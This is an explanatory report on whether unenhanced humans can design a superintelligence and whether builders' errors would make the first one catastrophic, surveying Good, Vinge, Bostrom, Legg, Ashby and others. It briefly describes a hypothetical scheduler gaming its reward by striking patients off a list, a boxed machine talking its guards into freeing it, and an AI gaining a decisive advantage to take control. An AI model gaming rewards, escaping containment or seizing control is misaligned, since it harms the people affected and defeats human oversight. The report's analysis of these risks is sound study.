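# Can unenhanced humans build a superintelligence, and how likely is human error to make the first one a catastrophe?

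## The two claims and how they are connected

A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. Mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1950s about whether people could, and about what would happen next. Two claims recur, which this report calls the capacity claim and the error claim. The capacity claim is that people with ordinary human intelligence may be unable to design a mind far greater than their own. The error claim is that if they do build one, a mistake in the first attempt is more likely to bring catastrophe than benefit.

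Someone who is sure of the capacity claim has little reason to worry about the error claim, since a machine that nobody can build cannot go wrong. It is still reasonable to take both claims seriously, because much depends on what "design" means. People sometimes make a thing work without being able to explain why it works, and both claims depend heavily on whether they could make a mind that way.

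### Basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, defined the term as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain", and he counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence along with book learning. This breadth is essential, so a chess program that can beat every grandmaster still falls far short, as AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out. Older writing uses other names for much the same thing, such as "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s and "transcendent mind" in the subtitle of the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1999).

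Cognitive enhancement means raising human intelligence itself by genetic, medical or implanted means, such as embryo selection, gene editing or brain implants. An unenhanced human is someone who has had no such enhancement. A memory implant would make a mathematician enhanced, but learning to program and working with a fast computer would not. Some writers define enhancement more broadly. Bostrom, for example, includes education, infant nutrition, notepads and spreadsheets among the ways to boost a brain. His list suits his purpose, but it would count nearly everyone alive as enhanced, so a claim about the limits of unenhanced people would apply to almost nobody.

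Training is the automatic adjustment of a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well, without anyone writing its reasoning by hand. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, described an early case, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. Random connections run from a grid of sensory points to a layer of intermediate units, each of which feeds one of two response units. An intermediate unit with x active excitatory inputs and y active inhibitory ones sends out (x − y)v, where v is a number that can change. The experimenter shows the machine a shape and chooses which response unit sends back a reinforcement signal that increases v. Good had heard only a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. He was interested in Rosenblatt's ambition to build a machine that would sort stimuli with no precise programming,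 and even without "previous understanding on our part" of the classes.

The reward is the score that training pushes a model to increase. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system with a high reward for a short waiting list. The system may learn to book appointments efficiently, but it may also learn to strike patients off the list, which earns the same reward. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its builders or humanity intend. A system that strikes patients off is misaligned because it pursues something else.

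### The claims stated separately

The capacity claim has a strong version and a weaker one. The strong version is that unenhanced people cannot produce a superintelligence by any method. The weaker version is that they cannot design one as an engineer designs a bridge, with a reason for every part, though some other method might work. Good recognized the difference early. He wrote that, on the face of it, one can hardly hope to imitate intelligence without understanding accurately what it is, but he called this impression "not logically watertight" because somebody might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. His point undercuts the easiest argument for the strong version but does not affect the weaker one.

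The error claim concerns the first build, meaning the first AI system, or generation of systems, that reaches superintelligence. A botched build contains a serious mistake that its makers neither intended nor caught. Such a mistake ends in catastrophe only if several further conditions hold. The flawed machine must still work well enough to be a superintelligence. The flaw must affect what the machine aims at or how it acts, and not merely make it slow. The machine must gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, could take control of the world if it tried. And people must be unable to correct the mistake afterwards; writers on the subject call the first occasion of that kind the first critical try. Hardly anyone would deny that human builders will make mistakes, but a person can accept this and still reject the error claim at any of these later steps.

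Opinions about it vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the strongest version. In a passage from their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which segyges quotes and attacks in *Counting arguments and AI*, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything close to current techniques and present understanding. The prediction concerns builders who know roughly what today's builders know, and allows for a different result from people who know a great deal more. Moravec, at the other extreme, expected intelligent machines to learn human skills and share human goals and values, so that people could regard them as children. Bostrom considered it an open question whether the consequences would be good or bad, and thought the answer might depend on the initial conditions people create, particularly on whether they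 design the first system's goals well.

### From Turing to Vinge

The worry that machines will take control is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and expected them to take control at some stage. Eight years later, Good added a mechanism. He argued that once people have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, they can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He proposed giving them the aim of serving human beings, but did not explain how. He also reasoned that if no artificial brain is of much use until it nears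 a critical size, the world will pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He therefore wanted to hurry work on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile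 enough to tell us how to ...".

The proviso is odd because Good was counting on the machine to supply knowledge that its builders lacked, yet they should trust its advice about control only if it is already docile. By then they have got the hardest part right without that advice. Good did recognize the stakes. He opened the paper with the statement that the survival of man depends on building the machine early, and a few pages later he tried to estimate the machine's value. Another writer had valued the economist J. M. Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more to the world. Good proposed a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but noted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

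Good wrote that people need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both to design an ultraintelligent machine. Yet he expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network, which would largely handle meaning by itself if its makers chose the parameters correctly and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. The makers would find the right parameters by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. The machine would then learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and instructing it would resemble instructing a child. On this account, people need some understanding, but more of the learning apparatus than of the finished mind. Good also thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He offered no calculation for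 this, so it remains a guess.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The essay lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge compared the first, the usual AI project, with what he called Intelligence Amplification, which ranges from better office software to implants and so includes much that isn't cognitive enhancement in the narrower sense. Amplification seemed easier to him because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems of development, whereas someone building a machine must first work out what people are and then build something that is all of that.

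He had hoped that amplification would also prove safer, but he reported that it had not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might even be more benign. He had no more faith in keeping a machine locked up, arguing that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards will eventually think of helpful advice that happens to set the prisoner free. He did not trust built-in rules either, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. These are arguments from analogy, with no experimental support.

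Vinge also sketched a world in which the capacity claim is true. In that world, hardware improves for a while, then levels off because people cannot automate the design work that further progress requires. They end up with very powerful machines, but none ever becomes a mind. He thought this unlikely, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Like Good, he also had a second picture, in which the decisive event might astonish the researchers who caused it, and they would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". A builder who stumbles on a mind while adjusting settings is in a very different position, especially on safety, from one who must first work out what people are.

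### Competence and the two requirements

Much of the argument is easier to follow as a comparison of three quantities. The builders' competence is *c*. The capability requirement, *k*, is the competence needed to build any superintelligence. The safety requirement, *s*, is the competence needed to build one whose aims are acceptable to people. Since a superintelligence with acceptable aims is still a superintelligence, *s* must be at least as high as *k*.

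If *c* is below *k*, the builders don't produce a superintelligence. If *c* is between *k* and *s*, they produce one but get it wrong. If *c* is at least *s*, they produce one and get it right. The capacity claim is that *c* may stay below *k* for as long as people remain unenhanced. The error claim is about how likely the first builders are to fall between *k* and *s*, and how bad it is if they do.

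Because competence grows over time, the gap between *k* and *s* matters more than how high they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 60, *c* rises by two points a year, and a team starts building in the first year it can. If *s* is 64, two more years of work would have made the build safe. If *s* is 90, the team would have to wait fifteen years, and so would every rival. Under competition, the first team to build tends to be one that has only just reached *k*, so it has very little competence to spare.

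The comparison is only an aid to explanation. Nobody has measured any of the three quantities, and competence is not a single number, since a team might be very good at making systems capable and careless about everything else. The thresholds are not sharp either, because luck also affects whether a team succeeds. The comparison is still useful for sorting proposals by what they would change. Cognitive enhancement and good machine assistants would raise *c*, and a dependable alignment method would lower *s*. Cheaper computing lowers *k* without raising *c*.

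### Why the answer to one claim bears on the other

In 2008 Yudkowsky held roughly that nobody can build a superintelligence without understanding in depth how minds work. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, passes on a summary in which trying to create intelligence without understanding it is a common way to fail. If the summary is right, *k* is high and the capacity claim has real force. But anyone who gained that understanding would know why the machine reasons as it does, and would probably also know how to give it acceptable aims, so *s* would be only a little above *k*. This is only probable, because understanding how to make something doesn't guarantee knowing what it will do. A chemist may know every step in the synthesis of a drug and still misjudge its effect on patients. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* likewise treats how to make a mind and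 whether that mind would benefit the world as separate questions.

The opposite assumption is that people can build a superintelligence without understanding it. A commenter under MinibearRex's post wrote that "You can build things you don't understand", and pointed to machine learning, which regularly produces procedures that work but that nobody can explain. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, similarly says that the more hardware builders have, the less understanding they are likely to need and the more likely they are to rely on brute force. On this assumption, *k* falls and the capacity claim weakens, but *s* does not change, so the band between them can become very wide.

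The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, gives a reason to expect *s* to stay high. *MIRI's Approach* grants that researchers could probably have gone a long way with neural networks without any formal understanding of probability theory. But it argues that for a system smarter than people, extensive testing is necessary but not sufficient. To be confident that the system will not find a bad solution nobody anticipated, its builders must also know how it searches for solutions and why they should expect only satisfactory ones. It is plausible that making a system safe takes more understanding than making it capable, because builders can see whether a machine is capable by trying it out, while good behaviour in trials is weaker evidence about situations the trials left out.

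Even so, a low *k* does not imply a wide gap. Training may be able to supply acceptable aims in the same way that it supplies ability, without the builders needing any more insight. Good's comparison with teaching a child suggests this, and Moravec's hopes depend on something like it. In that case both requirements fall together, and the first build may go well even if its builders cannot explain it. So evidence that people can build without understanding counts directly against the capacity claim, but it supports the error claim only if there is also some reason to think that safety is harder to get by the same means.

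Builders may also misjudge which band they are in. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. A team that knew it was in the middle band would have a strong motive to stop, but a team that thinks it has already reached *s* will go ahead. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this understanding is permanently out of human reach. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, says that intelligence is intelligible in principle, though researchers are a long way from understanding it today. The most pessimistic version of the error claim therefore requires only that humans become able to build a superintelligence well before they gain that understanding. It does not depend on the strong capacity claim or on any permanent limit on unenhanced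 minds.

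## Arguments that people cannot design a mind greater than their own

Philosophers, computer scientists and a physicist have offered arguments that bear on the capacity claim. A few, if sound, would support the strong version, which rules out every method. The others would support only the weaker version, which is about design.

### A maker can give only what it has

The oldest argument descends from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. The engine, she remarked, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed her remark as an objection to thinking machines. Applied to superintelligence, it becomes this argument:

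1. A machine does only what its makers know how to order it to do.
2. People do not know how to do intellectual work that is beyond them, so they cannot order a machine to do it.
3. Therefore no machine that people make will do intellectual work that is beyond them.

The first premise is true if it means that a computer carries out its instructions exactly, but the argument requires the stronger claim that the makers know where the instructions will lead. Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise. He attributed the objection to the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. A programmer can know the rules of chess perfectly, write a program that searches through possible moves, and lose to it every time, because she doesn't need to know the winning moves to write the program.

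Turing allowed that an idea put into a machine might produce a brief response and then die away, as a piano string does after the hammer strikes it. In an atomic pile above a certain size, by contrast, one neutron from outside can start a disturbance that keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could behave like the larger pile but left the question open. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby later answered more definitely that a designer who builds a machine that selects can get more out of it than he put in.

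In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) collected several newer arguments related to Lovelace's objection. Most are about a program trying to improve itself, but they apply equally well to people building a machine. One has the form of a proof. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then succeeds, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning would show that nobody can learn anything. A student who cannot do calculus can learn it in a course, and it would be odd to conclude that she could do calculus before the course.

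Another version uses algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A computer that receives no input cannot output a program much more complex than itself, because a description of the computer, plus a short instruction to run it, also describes the output. The same holds for a program that rewrites itself. Anyone can describe the *n*th version by giving the first version and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so a million generations of self-improvement add about 20 bits of complexity. Yampolskiy reports a proof along these lines by Matt Mahoney.

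The mathematics is sound, but it has little to do with ability. A billion random digits are very complex but can do nothing, while a short program that examined every line of play in checkers would play perfectly if it had enough time. The result also holds only if nothing comes in from outside, but human builders run experiments and give their machines data that no builder created. Yampolskiy also mentions the suggestion that producing more intelligence may be impossible for the same reason as perpetual motion. Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, but nobody has found a similar law for intelligence, and such a law would prevent ordinary parents from having a brilliant child.

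### Classes of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician, gave the idea a stricter form in *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that human-level AI will probably lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to superintelligence.

Bringsjord sorted information processors by what they can compute in principle. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that follows a finite list of rules, and it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. A super-Turing machine could do more, such as determine for every program whether it will ever stop, which Turing proved no Turing machine can do. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers reports two arguments based on this division. In the main one, Turing-level systems can never create super-Turing systems,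 so a chain of machines that begins with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. In the second, people are themselves super-Turing while AI is not, so AI cannot reach even the human level.

Chalmers objected that the main argument equates intelligence with computational class. If people are Turing-level, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of it. A superintelligence might therefore belong to that class too. Chalmers also pointed out that the impossibility result covers only a narrow kind of creation, in which a machine uses only its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, a Turing-level AI might use them to build a super-Turing machine.

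The range of intelligence from mouse to Einstein is evidence that minds smarter than ordinary people are possible, but it is weak evidence about how hard they are to build. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that share a design, though some barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing a tank takes an afternoon, while inventing the rocket car took a couple of centuries. If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, as Grace thinks it may, then a genius is a person whose brain has few such defects, and the gap between dull and brilliant people is a poor guide to how hard it is to design something better than either. This doesn't undermine Chalmers's reply to Bringsjord, which requires only that smarter minds be possible.

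The second argument depends on the claim that people are super-Turing, meaning that they can do what no computer can. Bringsjord, in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, complains that researchers can no longer be content with the general creed that intelligence is information processing, but this does not establish the claim. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to derive a similar claim from Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Chalmers thinks these attempts fail. William Rapaport, who takes the opposite side from Bringsjord in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that cognition is not computable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is not computable.

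Even if people were super-Turing, Bringsjord's argument would also need the premise that they can build only Turing-level machines. Penrose himself thinks the brain is a mechanical system that uses certain quantum processes, which engineers could presumably use too.

### What a mind can grasp

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in 1989, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. A defender of the capacity claim can argue that designing a mind requires grasping how it works, that people are cognitively closed to the workings of a greater mind, and that they therefore cannot design one.

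McGinn's argument gives little support to the middle premise, because it is about consciousness. He argued that people know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, so they never form the concept that would link the two. A builder who wants a machine that does excellent research does not need to solve that problem. Chalmers also separates intelligence from consciousness when he proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour. People may be unable to understand the workings of a greater mind, but the existence of some subjects they cannot understand is no evidence that this is one of them.

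An old saying, usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, holds that if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. Yampolskiy argues that understanding falls further behind as minds grow. A squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works, and a system that becomes more complex might need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He also argues that a system needs all its memory to model itself, so it has none left to record the result. If it writes the result down elsewhere, the notes become part of the system and it must model them too.

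This regress arises only for a complete copy of oneself. A mechanic can understand an engine without keeping track of every molecule in it, and what she knows fits easily in her head. A person who designs a new mind is also not modelling her own. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who replied to Chalmers, claimed that designing a greater intelligence does require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that people might first copy a brain in physical detail and then learn the theory by experimenting on the copy. Machine learning might also reach intelligence by a route very different from the human one.

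The saying and the squirrel also assume that one person must understand the whole design. Probably no one understands every part of a modern airliner, yet companies build them, because an engine specialist can tell a wing specialist what the engine weighs and how much thrust it produces without explaining the metallurgy of the turbine blades. A group can understand far more than any of its members, provided that what they are building can be divided into parts that affect one another in a few known ways.

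It is much less certain that a mind can be divided into parts that specialists can understand separately. The physicist Michael Nielsen has written that neural networks have large numbers of parameters with extremely complex interactions, so reliable general statements about them are exceedingly difficult to establish. If a machine's behavior depends on thousands of parts acting at once, specialists who each know one part may be unable to predict it. This is a serious practical difficulty for anyone who hopes to design a mind by understanding how it works, but it reflects present knowledge and may not be permanent. Yampolskiy remarks that human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and do not understand how it produces their intelligence. For most of history, people did not understand how heredity in general worked either.

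### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a mathematical limit on one kind of design. The paper considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and always gives a guess about the next symbol, and it learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

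For every predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the symbols before it. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence it cannot learn must have a complexity greater than *n*. Since that sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, the predictor's own complexity must be at least *n*, up to a fixed constant. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, such as a long random string followed by only zeros, but it cannot learn all the sequences up to a high level of complexity.

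Legg proves that predictors with this power exist and need only be slightly more complex than *n*. His predictor runs all programs of length *n* or less in parallel and follows one that fits the data. But the proof doesn't show how to build this predictor, because that requires knowing in advance how many of the programs generate an endless sequence, and no general method can compute that number.

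Legg's second theorem is that, for large enough *n*, nobody can prove that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Imagine a program that works through all possible proofs in some formal system until it finds such a proof, and then prints the predictor. The program is short, because it contains only a fixed set of instructions and the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits to write if *n* is a million. If the search succeeded, this program would be a short description of the predictor. But by the first theorem, the predictor's shortest description is about a million bits long. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and no such proof exists if the system is consistent. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of formal system, such proofs become impossible once *n* is on the order of 1,000.

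Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extended the conclusion to agents that learn from reward, since they must predict which actions will bring reward. The theorem does not prevent someone from testing ten thousand predictors and keeping the best, because doing so requires no proof about them. She might even find a predictor with the full power Legg describes, though she couldn't prove that it had that power.

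The theorem is weaker support for the capacity claim than it appears, because it relates a predictor to the sequences it can learn, not to the person who made it. The same limit applies to an enhanced mathematician and to a superintelligence designing its successor. The sequences that require complex predictors also take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg shows that one fixed, simple predictor will eventually learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol some program can write in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That predictor is far too slow to use, so the result doesn't establish how complex a practical predictor of the physical world has to be.

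### Whether learning a human-like mind is feasible

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that builders who lack a proof cannot succeed by learning from data either. They claimed to prove that an engineer would fail even under ideal conditions, including error-free examples of human behaviour and any learning method that anyone might ever invent. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are at best decoys for human cognition.

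In their formal problem, a situation is a string of symbols, such as a conversation so far, and a behaviour is a response to it. The learner draws pairs of situations and behaviours from some distribution. It must then output, in feasible time, a program of limited size that responds suitably more often than random choice would, by a non-negligible margin. Computer scientists usually count a method as feasible if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than 10³⁰.

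The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for learning human behaviour would give a fast method for a second problem, which researchers believe has none. In the second problem, the engineer is given inputs with yes-or-no labels and guaranteed that either some short program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. She has to determine which is true. If she had a feasible learner for human behaviour, she could give it the labelled inputs as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program did noticeably better than guessing, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second would. Standard assumptions in complexity theory imply that nobody can solve this problem quickly, so under those assumptions the feasible learner does not exist.

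Guerzhoy (2024) found the gap in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Van Rooij and colleagues' introduction is about the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but the proof in their appendix allows any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no feasible learner can cope with every such distribution, including ones constructed to hide their pattern. A learner of human behaviour has to cope with only one distribution, which may be easier, just as a 1 followed by 999 zeros is easy to factor even though nobody knows a fast way to factor every thousand-digit number.

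To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to this. The proof would need to define "human-like" precisely, and it would have to allow for the fact that any real learning system favours some patterns over others, since those preferences may suit the data it meets. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

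Predictive text gives another reason to doubt that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case. The theorem requires the learned program to do only somewhat better than chance, and a phone that suggests the next word of a message already does that for one small piece of human behaviour. No single device can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with size, but it would be surprising if behaviour with no learnable pattern were so easy to predict in part. Even a sound proof would be about human-like minds, whereas a superintelligence has to outdo people at intellectual tasks and need not respond as they would.

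### The size of the search

The physicist Stephen Hsu makes a less formal case in his Nautilus article *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. He describes AI as a search through an effectively infinite number of possible programs, only a tiny subset of which would behave intelligently. Evolution found some of these by brute force, using trillions of organisms over billions of years. He thinks people underestimate how hard intelligence is to create because they are surrounded by examples of it. He compares them to islanders who find aircraft wreckage from the Second World War and imagine they could make aluminium propellers.

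He adds that AI research already pushes even very bright people to their limits. When he wrote, engineers could tune deep neural networks, but they found the results mysterious, and the theory was primitive. He suggests that the inner workings of a complex machine intelligence may turn out to be incomprehensible to human minds, "or at least the human minds of today." A researcher might get lucky and find a design that works better for reasons she can't understand, but he finds it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper comprehension.

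Hsu expects genetic methods to raise human intelligence, and the smarter people who result to help design, build and program smarter machines, but he does not claim that unenhanced people cannot build a superintelligence. Better minds would invent better learning methods, which would help to produce better minds. He also foresees vast machine intellects, some evolving entirely inside computers, and thinks machines may eventually surpass even enhanced people. He was then an adviser to a genomics company and had founded its laboratory for cognitive genomics, so he had some stake in the genetic part of this forecast.

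The argument is weakest on systematic improvement. Hsu himself reports that neural networks had recently passed human performance on several narrow tasks while remaining what he calls a black art, so people were already improving systems they didn't understand well. The number of possible programs matters less than whether a searcher can tell when she is getting closer. Yampolskiy says that searching through all possible mind designs is hopeless without information to narrow the search, but real builders always have some, since each new system starts from one that partly works.

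A search for a more intelligent program still needs a test of intelligence, and Yampolskiy's doubts about such tests are harder to dismiss. If one program is better at chess and another at poker, it isn't obvious which is more intelligent, and the science of testing for intelligence beyond the natural human range is at an early stage. The difficulty is smaller for tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find. A mathematician can verify a proof she could never have discovered, and a weak player can see that he has lost. People have no comparable check for judgements such as those about long-term policy or whether advice is wise, so a search could easily select a machine that only seems better at them.

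### Which methods the arguments limit

Very few of these arguments would apply to every method. Physics limits computing, but Yampolskiy says that people are obviously far from the limit, and Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to it. Bringsjord's argument from classes of machine would rule out success by any builder, enhanced or not, but only if a superintelligence must be super-Turing and nobody can build a super-Turing machine. Chalmers also allows that even human-level AI might be impossible if nonphysical processes help to drive the brain and no machine can reproduce them. He finds little evidence for this but does not consider the matter entirely settled. A repaired version of van Rooij and colleagues' proof would rule out learning from behaviour as a method, but not copying a brain.

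Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. They also do not rule out that another kind of theory could succeed.

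Cognitive closure, Legg's second theorem and Hsu's worry about comprehension all limit what people can design by understanding it. People who cannot understand a mind cannot plan it part by part, but they may still find it by trial and error. As long as such a search works, these arguments do little to raise the capability requirement, *k*, from the earlier comparison. They may raise the safety requirement, *s*, a good deal if MIRI is right that testing alone cannot show that a system smarter than people is safe.

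It is possible in principle to prove that a particular machine is safe. Rice's theorem, a standard result about computation, rules out only a general procedure that can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy notes that people avoid this obstacle when they design a program for a specific goal instead of picking one arbitrarily. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues, against an earlier paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether it is possible to decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Builders who found their machine by trial and error, and cannot explain how it works, would still have to find a proof that it is safe.

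## How selection, training and machine help get past the limits of understanding

Trial and error can produce a machine that its makers cannot explain. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked whether it can also produce one more able than its makers. He used chess as an example of a more general question, whether a machine can ever show more design than its designer put into it.

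### Selection as an amplifier

Ashby's chess machine needs random changes to its way of playing, which a noisy electronic component can provide. It tries a change, plays some games, and keeps the change if it wins more often. The designer has to know the rules of chess and how to recognize a win, but not what good play looks like, because the results of the games separate good changes from bad ones.

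A machine that chooses what to try at random can learn things about chess that its designer never knew, because each finished game shows that one way of playing beat another. The engineer Julian Bigelow objected that noise adds no information, so a machine that gets its ideas from random numbers should end up knowing no more than its designer told it. He was right that random numbers contain no facts about chess, but the random numbers only determine what the machine tries next, and it learns from the results. If the machine plays only itself, those results follow from the rules, and a calculator with unlimited time could have worked them out in advance. The designer has no such calculator, so he can still learn something new from them.

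Four years later, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby extended the idea to any problem too hard for people. He claimed such a machine was possible "even though the constructors are themselves quite averagely human". He thought that producing ideas is easy and that intelligence lies in choosing among them. A doodling child may write down a correct trigonometric identity, but will just as readily write down a false one. Ashby calculated that if someone read the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a code, the correct identity would appear over a hundred thousand times a second.

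A small selection can lead to a much larger one. Someone who chooses Green from the two plumbers they know makes one bit of selection. The secretary who then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 makes 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener selects only a sieve, which then removes all the stones. Ashby compared this with a stoker, who uses a little muscle power to release far more power from coal.

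Ashby had also built a device that worked this way, the Homeostat. Its four boxes of components, each with a needle, acted on one another through feedback. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its internal connections according to a table of random numbers until the needles were stable. The table offered about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which would succeed. The Homeostat demonstrated only the principle, since centring four needles is much easier than solving a problem that defeats people.

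### A hundred switches

Trying every possibility can take too long. Ashby imagined a chessboard with ten white and ten black pieces, each with about six possible moves. He estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves this way. But he argued that a search seldom has to try everything.

Suppose a machine has 100 on-off switches and its designer does not know the correct position of any of them. She can run the machine and read a score, the number of switches set correctly. If she just tries whole combinations until one is perfect, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. At a million a second, trying them all would take about 40 million billion years.

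She could instead start from a random setting, in which about half the switches will be right, and flip one switch at random. If the score rises she leaves the switch in its new position, and if it falls she flips it back. When *w* switches are wrong, the chance that a random flip corrects one of them is *w*/100, so the next improvement takes 100/*w* trials on average. The first takes two trials and the last takes a hundred. The expected total is

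100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450.

This also gives a numerical answer to Bigelow. The starting position was no better than coin tossing, so it gave her no information about the correct setting. That setting amounts to 100 bits, one for each switch, and all of them came from the score. Even if each trial reveals only "better" or "worse", which is at most one bit, 450 trials are more than enough to supply them. She does not need the noise, since flipping each switch once in order would take only 100 trials.

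The calculation assumes that each switch helps or harms independently of the others. Suppose instead that the switches work in 50 pairs, and that a pair scores 2 if both are right, 1 if both are wrong and 0 if only one is right. If both switches in a pair are wrong, flipping either one lowers the score, so the designer undoes the flip and the pair stays wrong. On average she ends with 25 pairs right, 25 pairs wrong and a score of 75 out of 100, which no single flip can improve. She could escape by flipping two switches at once, but if she doesn't know how they are paired, there are 4,950 combinations to try. In the worst case, every setting except the perfect one scores zero, and she is back to searching 2¹⁰⁰ settings. The intractability theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns patterns that someone may have hidden about as thoroughly as that perfect setting.

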